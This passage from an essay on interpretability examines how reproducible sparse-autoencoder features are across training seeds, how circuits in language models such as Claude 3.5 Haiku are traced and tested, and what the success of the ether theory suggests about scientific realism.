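Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them to maximize their average cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder comparisons, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

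A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. But it is far higher than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. So the 42% are good evidence that something in the activations leads latents to particular directions.

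Many of the unshared latents also looked like features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model used that description to predict where the latent was active and scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more sparse autoencoders, and about 35% of an average dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

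In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the seventh layer of GPT-2 with 96 different seeds, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if its direction had a counterpart there, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them and 10% in at most 5%.

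The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the automatic explanations of stable latents but only 4% of those of unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11% and 39% respectively. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

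Published rates of agreement vary widely. Leask and colleagues also compared two seeds, and Shi and colleagues give their result as 94%:

| Network | Latents in each dictionary | Latents with a counterpart | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 94% | Leask and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

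The rows differ in more than dictionary size, and Paulo and Belrose's rule is the strictest because it also compares the encoders. But Paulo and Belrose found the same decline when they changed only the number of latents. We would expect the opposite if small dictionaries roughly outlined a definite list of features and larger ones filled it in. More training helps up to a point: Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

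Stability also depends on the type of sparse autoencoder. With the penalty shown above, 81% of Gerasimov and colleagues' latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the dictionary accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations. TopK accounted for 89%, but only 52% of its latents were stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, concluded the opposite, that TopK is more consistent. They paired latents from different seeds and found an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK on language-model activations. They take this as evidence that researchers can achieve consistency if they aim for it. Nobody has fully explained the conflict. One suggestion is that the studies had different numbers of dead latents, which never activate.

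There is less evidence about the effect of changing the training text. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) varied the text samples along with the starting weights and reported that its results were robust, but it compared only two seeds.

### What two runs can still agree on

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. We can describe any point on a sheet of paper using two axes, but many different pairs of axes work equally well. They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The sparse autoencoders did, however, recover something close to the plane itself.

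In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one seed also spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another. This is weaker evidence than the artificial example, because the subspace's effective dimension is roughly 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would also capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction.

Two dictionaries can also have similar directions but differ in which latents are active for the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M, with 40 active at a time. After pairing, the directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But for a given activation, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one dictionary were also active in the other. These shared latents made up 40% of those active in either. They also proved that, for some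 dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well using different latents. An explanation of why a model gave a particular answer could therefore change with the seed even if the dictionary hardly changed.

### Agreement from a shared start

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK dictionaries trained on the vision model DINOv2 had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between seeds. To make the dictionaries more stable, the paper proposes requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. Dictionaries trained this way agreed much better.

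Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this improvement to the starting point. Fel and colleagues had used a clustering algorithm to choose the initial directions, and it gave the same directions in every run. The dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint by measuring the average distance between paired directions, which is 1 minus their similarity:

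| Type | Starting directions | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK | Shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary sparse autoencoders that shared a starting point agreed with each other better than archetypal ones did. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different starting directions on Pythia, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK it fell to 0.17. They tried only one set of training options and one class of images, so the archetypal constraint might help in other settings.

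Sparse autoencoders that start from the same directions are not independent in the way the 1908 estimates of Avogadro's number were, so their agreement is weak evidence about the network. The ordinary runs are better evidence because they started from unrelated directions and moved towards each other during training.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error because they captured information it had missed. Latents that resembled existing ones usually increased the error because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice.

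Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. To see whether these latents were combinations of parts, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It used about four parts for each direction and accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

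The training loss can produce such combinations even if the network represents their parts separately. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by two perpendicular unit vectors. For a blue square with strength 1 in each, separate latents add 2α to the loss. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2 and adds only 1.41α. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of nine latents can reach a lower loss by storing the nine combinations instead of the six properties.

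Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from Makelov and colleagues, who generated artificial data in 100 dimensions from only two features. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The splitting of a latent into finer ones is therefore not evidence that the network makes those finer distinctions.

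A general latent can also fail to activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers, which researchers call absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", which had its own latent. Someone who looked only at the texts that activated the S latent most strongly would not notice the gap.

The number of latents is thus mostly a choice researchers make before training, and it is no more a count of features than Exner's measurements were the speed of his particles. Reconstruction error doesn't provide a natural stopping point either. For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that a dictionary of F latents leaves unexplained with 0.186 + 2.708/F^0.317. By this formula, going from 16,384 latents to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. The decline is gradual, with no sudden change that might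 mark the true number of features.

### Recovering features planted in artificial data

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions out of F, and that different combinations always give different activations. A sufficiently varied set of examples then determines the directions completely, apart from their order and scale. The theorem guarantees that some set of

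k × (the number of ways to choose k of the F directions)²

examples is enough. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make a related argument from the theory of recovering sparse signals. They also assume that a modest number of underlying variables is active in each input.

Song and colleagues tested the idea with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them present at a time. There are 560 ways to choose 3 directions from 16, so the theorem's sample size is 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. With 50,000 examples, TopK still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the version with a penalty. Agreement between seeds rose along with similarity to the true directions, which supports using agreement between seeds as a guide to accuracy when the true directions are unknown. But the theorem offers little reassurance about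 language models, because with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, its sample size exceeds 10^360.

Good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK autoencoders found 99.9% of them under the same conditions.

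Nelson and colleagues compared artificial and real activations using the same method. They gave their sparse autoencoder a more powerful encoder, which works out the latents in several steps, and allowed latents to be negative:

| Activations | Similarity of directions between seeds | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 4,096 random directions | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Artificial, directions in clusters | 0.932 | 0.873 |
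| Pythia 160M | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On Pythia, the improved version rebuilt activations more accurately than ordinary TopK, but its results agreed slightly less from seed to seed. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, whereas the artificial ones were built to be. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The procedure was almost perfectly consistent on artificial data, where its assumptions held, but gave inconsistent results on a real network, so success on artificial data is not enough to validate a dictionary.

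### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether latents make sense only when the network has learned something. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and the randomised models. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent.

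The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. In another version, each occurrence of a word entered the trained network as fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the scores do measure something, but a network can score well without training.

The likely reason is that a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time. A latent that responds only to the word "lion" is easy to explain, and a sparse autoencoder can find one even if the network has learned nothing about lions. Heap and colleagues measured how varied the words were that activated each latent. The variety increased in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, but it did not increase in the later layers of random networks.

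This control works like the nineteenth-century experiments that ruled out causes of Brownian motion one at a time. Untrained networks also produce high interpretability scores, so these scores are not evidence that a network learned the features. But the latents of trained networks are not necessarily artefacts. A trained network may contain the same simple latents as a random one along with others that reflect learning, and an average score can hide the difference.

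Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their comparison of seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the explanations could still score well. In networks trained on chess games, researchers can check latents against the position of the pieces. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues could reconstruct the board from the best dictionaries with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a random network. However, simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had missed some of the information in the activations.

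Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but limited what the sparse autoencoder could learn, for example by fixing its directions at random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, against 0.72. In a more demanding test, Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 works out who receives an object in a sentence by changing only a few latents. Random directions did markedly worse there, so this test, unlike the fact-editing one, gave evidence that the learned directions mattered.

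### Other routes to the same feature

Every dictionary considered so far depends on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. If this is wrong, the dictionaries could agree and all be misleading, just as an error in the assumed energy of Perrin's grains would have affected all his grain measurements alike. A linear probe doesn't need this assumption. To make one, researchers label examples of a concept, such as texts that mention a dog, and find the direction that best separates them from other examples.

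According to Shi and colleagues, Bal in 2026 compared probes for 83 concepts with a published GPT-2 dictionary. Only 7 of the concepts had a latent whose similarity to the probe's direction exceeded 0.5, and one of those 7 latents had no causal effect. This agreement is poor, but it isn't a clear refutation, because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction in which the network stores it. A detector also has to ignore overlapping features. A fairer test would need a theory of how the two directions should be related.

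Probes are also better than latents at detecting concepts that researchers can name in advance. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and five methods that learn from labelled examples all outperformed latents. Another 2025 comparison, by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested dictionaries under conditions that might have favoured them, such as very few examples or wrong labels. Classifiers built on latents still did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported negative results on practical tasks that year.

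These results matter to anyone building a monitor for a language model, but they are only indirect evidence about whether features exist. A network might divide "mentions a dog" among several features of its own, none of which would be a good dog detector. Dictionaries can also help researchers notice concepts that nobody had thought to label, a benefit the comparisons did not measure.

So far, no quantity from sparse autoencoders plays the role that Avogadro's number played for atoms. The number of latents depends on the dictionary, and their strengths depend partly on the seed. The directions of the most stable latents come closest, since about half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared almost every time. But no theory predicts what those directions should be, and probes have mostly not confirmed them.

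Groups of latents may be more reproducible than single ones. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Such circles, whose seven or twelve positions come from the calendar, recur across models, and researchers can test them by intervention, as they did with the circles for modular addition.

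## Circuits traced in large language models

A circle of weekdays is a pattern in a network's activations, and a circuit should explain how one such pattern produces another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in its own language models. The method builds a circuit from latents, which can differ from one dictionary to the next, but researchers then check the circuit by changing the original model. If the changes have the effects the circuit predicts, this is also evidence for its latents, however researchers found them.

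### A readable copy of the network

A language model has attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Both read from a running total called the residual stream and add their results to it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the neurons with a "cross-layer transcoder". A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts what a layer of neurons will produce from what it receives. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the strengths of the latents there are

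aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer l is therefore a sum of contributions from all the latents up to that layer. Training favours accurate predictions and few active latents, as with a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

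This copy is too inaccurate to study by itself. On text where the next token was not obvious, the best copy of a small 18-layer model predicted the same token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms and hold attention at the values it had in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

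With attention fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is its strength multiplied by a weight. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" latent has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" latent, and that an error term adds 0.3 to "Texas". "Texas" then has strength 2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5. If its weight to a "say Austin" latent is 0.5, it contributes 0.75 to that latent. Setting "Dallas" to zero should reduce "Texas" to 0.3 (if its threshold is below 0.3) and the contribution from "Texas" to "say Austin" to 0.15.

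An attribution graph is a map of all these effects for one prompt. It can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the latents and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then manually group latents with similar roles and label the groups.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". They found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with the rhyme mattering only at the last word, because it produces one token at a time. The graph led them to a new hypothesis, that changing the "rabbit" and "habit"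 latents at the line break would change how the line ended.

The researchers labeled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects of any intervention. They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated a "green" latent found in another poem. This made "green" a likely last word when they intervened at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. If the latent simply made the word "green" more likely wherever it was active, intervening near the end of the line should have worked at least as well. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead.

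In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. The injection could override the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends with "hare". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model had not planned a word in the other poems or the transcoder had missed the latents.

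Two studies from 2026 looked for planning in other models. *What's the plan?* reports altering planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding to their activations a direction calculated from the average difference between two sets of examples. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families. But when they copied activations from one run into another, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

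Both results can be right, because an added direction may push a model towards a word even if the model doesn't normally use such information at that point. Likewise, the 70% figure shows only that the model can respond to an injected word. The experiments that suppressed "rabbit" are better evidence that the model's original line depended on a plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph finds the last digit. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the answer as roughly 92. Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

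The architecture requires an intermediate step something like the latent for "6 plus 9". Before the threshold, a latent's input is the sum of one contribution from the first number and one from the second. Suppose a latent could detect sums of 5 directly, and so was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for those two problems have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, although their sums are 4 and 6. A latent therefore can't detect a sum in one step. This deduction applies to every network of this kind, so it is more like the formulas for modular addition than like the rest of the graph, which the researchers had to read off one prompt.

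The team tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group of latents in turn. Reversing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, as the graph predicted, and the model answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. They advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

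Lindsey and colleagues got a better result in a different setting. They found that the "6 plus 9" latent was also active in academic citations, including one where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. The correct year is 1995. When they replaced the latent with one for "9 plus 9", which should change the last digit to 8, the model answered 1998. This is good evidence for the labels, because the researchers had worked them out on ordinary sums and most wrong labels would have led them to expect a different digit.

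### Whether, which way and how much

A circuit can predict that an intervention will change the output, in which direction it will change, or by how much. Predicting only that something will change is easy, because damaging almost any important part of a network changes its output. A prediction of direction includes naming the answer that will replace the original one. Most of the published checks on attribution graphs are of this grade:

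| Intervention | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas prompt | The answer becomes Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" in the citation | The last digit becomes 8 | 1998 |
| Inject "rabbit" or "green" at the line break | The line ends with that word | It did in 70% of cases |
| Reverse "ends in 6" in 36 + 59 | The last-digit path weakens and the size path does not | As predicted, and the answer became 98 |

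None of these predictions was quantitative. The theory of planning did not imply that 70% of lines would end with the injected word, so 40% or 95% would have fitted it equally well.

The researchers also adjusted the interventions in ways that make effect sizes hard to interpret. Setting latents to zero often changed too little, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. In one experiment on antonyms, they had to activate the replacement latents at six times their natural strength. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These adjustments would not easily produce "Sacramento" by accident, but they make the reported effects larger than a typical intervention would give.

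Some of the checks could hardly have failed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if latent A acts directly on latent B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the weight between them and attention are both fixed. It is more informative to check whether the effect continues from B to later latents and to the output. In the Dallas example, a drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" is weak evidence, while a change in the model's answer is much stronger.

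An attribution graph implies how large each effect should be, as the invented numbers for Dallas showed, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to test these sizes. They removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on other latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be larger, but a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted sizes were right.

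They then made the same changes to the corrected copy and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers, their directions drifted apart and their sizes became badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did worse, though one would expect the opposite if they came closer to the parts the model really uses. The team suspects that the copy's fixed rescaling of activations caused the errors in size. It calls its validation "very coarse" and says that, ideally, researchers should be able to predict how changing any latent at any layer would affect any other.

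A mismatch in the size of an effect does not by itself show that the circuits are wrong. The particle speeds Exner measured also varied in the right direction but had the wrong magnitude, and the error was in his measurement, not in kinetic theory.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say the published examples are successes. Attention is one major reason for the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why attention picked that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

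### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes its checks, other circuits may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute XOR by checking for "either input but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

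The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and kept every interpretation that fitted the activations. This gave an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal variables under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

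As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one superfluous neuron counts as a separate explanation, and so does the same algorithm in a different place. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a network's behaviour on it rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Some explanations also attribute different algorithms to the same network, and they can't all be right about how it works.

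Choosing the simplest explanation would not have narrowed the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want only to predict and control a network may not need a single explanation. Joshi and colleagues offer a comparison that suggests another approach. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Rival circuits might likewise need a new kind of intervention. The 159 matches had already passed every test that swaps values between inputs, so more such swaps could not separate them.

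### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The tests that swap values are called interchange interventions. Suppose a text introduces Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to the other person. A simple algorithm for naming the recipient has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Here the giver was named second, so the algorithm outputs the name that came first, "Juana". If we copy in the variable's value from a text where the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network's activations and check whether the network also outputs "Kristi". Interchange accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

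To make the swap, researchers need a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it.

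Two of the assumptions show why. If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input the network received. If some activation produces each possible output, the map can replace the current activation with one that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on Pythia language models, using the task with the two names. With a complicated map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. A perfect score from an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

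In the experiments on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout training, but a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This suggests that the linear map was measuring something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model.

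The other reply is to test the map on cases held out of its training. The complicated map worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences also had new names. A map that had captured how the model tracks givers and recipients should not have depended on which names it had seen. Held-out tests must therefore differ from the training examples in some way that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant.

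Attribution graphs are less prone to this problem. Each latent reads and writes along fixed directions, and the transcoder is trained to predict activations accurately, not to make interventions succeed. But choosing the most effective layers and strengths afterwards reintroduces a little of the same freedom.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests. The circuit alone should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. With the circuit removed, the rest of the network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Each connection in the circuit should matter more than irrelevant connections added for comparison.

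They applied the tests to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. For comparison, they also used two networks compiled from computer programs, where the true circuit was known:

| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
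| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuit for choosing a later year completes texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". It reproduced the model's behaviour equally well after about half its connections were removed. The same was true of the circuit for naming a recipient after about a fifth of its connections were removed.

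Failing these tests does not make a circuit worthless, since even the two circuits at the bottom of the table reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They seem to cover roughly the right region, with some parts missing and others superfluous. The passes also need caution, because a circuit passes the first two tests if the data reveal no problem, and the study did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. The nodes of these circuits are whole attention heads and layers, so the results don't carry over directly to graphs of latents.

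### Training networks with few connections

Another response is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

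*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights in these models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. Having fewer connections should also reduce the number of possible rival circuits. Researchers could check this by repeating the search of Méloux and colleagues on small networks trained with and without sparse weights.

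A circuit found in a specially trained sparse model may not exist in an ordinary one. The OpenAI team has tried to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary model. It trains the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. Two models can exchange activations successfully and still compute their answers differently, so the bridges need independent support, as Perrin's assumption about the energy of his grains did.

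### Agreement between replacement models

Of the three conditions, possible refutation is the one that attribution graphs come closest to meeting. The rhyme experiment refuted the improvisation hypothesis, and the citation experiment could have produced any of nine other digits. But the published checks could refute a claim about the direction of an effect much more easily than a claim about its size.

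Once researchers have trained a transcoder, they can calculate every connection in the graph for a prompt, but those connections are determined only relative to that transcoder. Researchers cannot explain the error terms, which sometimes dominate the graph. When a request for malicious code had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace why the model refused.

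Findings about addition show some agreement across models and methods. Ameisen and colleagues found similar latents in the 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they note that earlier work on individual neurons had also found separate mechanisms for size and for final digits. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models also fit these findings, though imperfectly, because some important latents, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, have no natural description in terms of circles.

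The structure of a graph, including the number of steps it shows in a computation, can still depend heavily on the tool. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them "Copenhagen" latents. The cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the team acknowledges that it may hide a process in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforce each other.

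Researchers could compare such tools without matching their latents. They could use each of two transcoders of different types to predict how much a given change to the original model's activations would alter the probability of "Denmark". They would fix the layer and strength in advance, then make the change. Both predictions would concern the same measurable number, so they could differ, and both could be wrong.

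## Whether numerical prediction should be the standard

Two transcoders could both predict the probability of "Denmark" correctly without either identifying anything real in the model. Physicists once made very accurate predictions from a theory of the ether, which does not exist. For most of the nineteenth century, they explained light as waves in this invisible elastic medium, which they thought filled all space.

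### Correct predictions from the ether

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, for a prize offered by the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, favored the particle theory of light. He showed that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the center of the shadow of a round disc. All points on the disc's edge are equally far from the center of the shadow, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel later proposed that the ether vibrates at right angles to the light's direction of travel. According to *Waves, Particles, Independent Tests and the Limits of Inductivism*, this let him explain polarization, which Thomas Young's earlier wave theory could not.

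In the wave theory of light, separate methods even agreed on the wavelengths. Young used Newton's measurements of the colours of thin films to calculate wavelengths from about 0.42 micrometres for violet to 0.68 for red, and experiments on interference and diffraction gave values in the same range.

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) uses such cases to argue against scientific realism, the view that theories in mature sciences are typically close to the truth and that their terms refer to real things. The ether theory was successful even though the ether does not exist, so the success of a theory about atoms or features does not guarantee that they exist.

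Realists usually reply that success supports only the parts of a theory that produce it. Fresnel's formulas for the light reflected from glass also follow from Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, which physicists still use without an ether. Saatsi (2005) examines the change from Fresnel's theory to Maxwell's and defends belief only in the properties responsible for the success. Stanford (2003) thinks such defences win only Pyrrhic victories. One problem is that the idle parts of a theory are easier to identify after a later theory has dropped them. Maxwell himself believed in the ether, and most of his contemporaries could not imagine a wave without something to carry it.

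Physicists could have noticed at the time, however, that nobody had measured the ether. The speed of such a wave in an elastic medium is

speed = √(stiffness / density).

The speed of light fixes the ratio of the ether's stiffness to its density, but doubling both leaves that speed unchanged, just as doubling N and halving the mass of a molecule left the pressure of a gas the same. Fresnel assumed that the ether is denser in glass than in air. James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann assumed that it has the same density everywhere and differs in stiffness. They also assumed a different direction of vibration, and got the same brightness for reflected light as Fresnel did.

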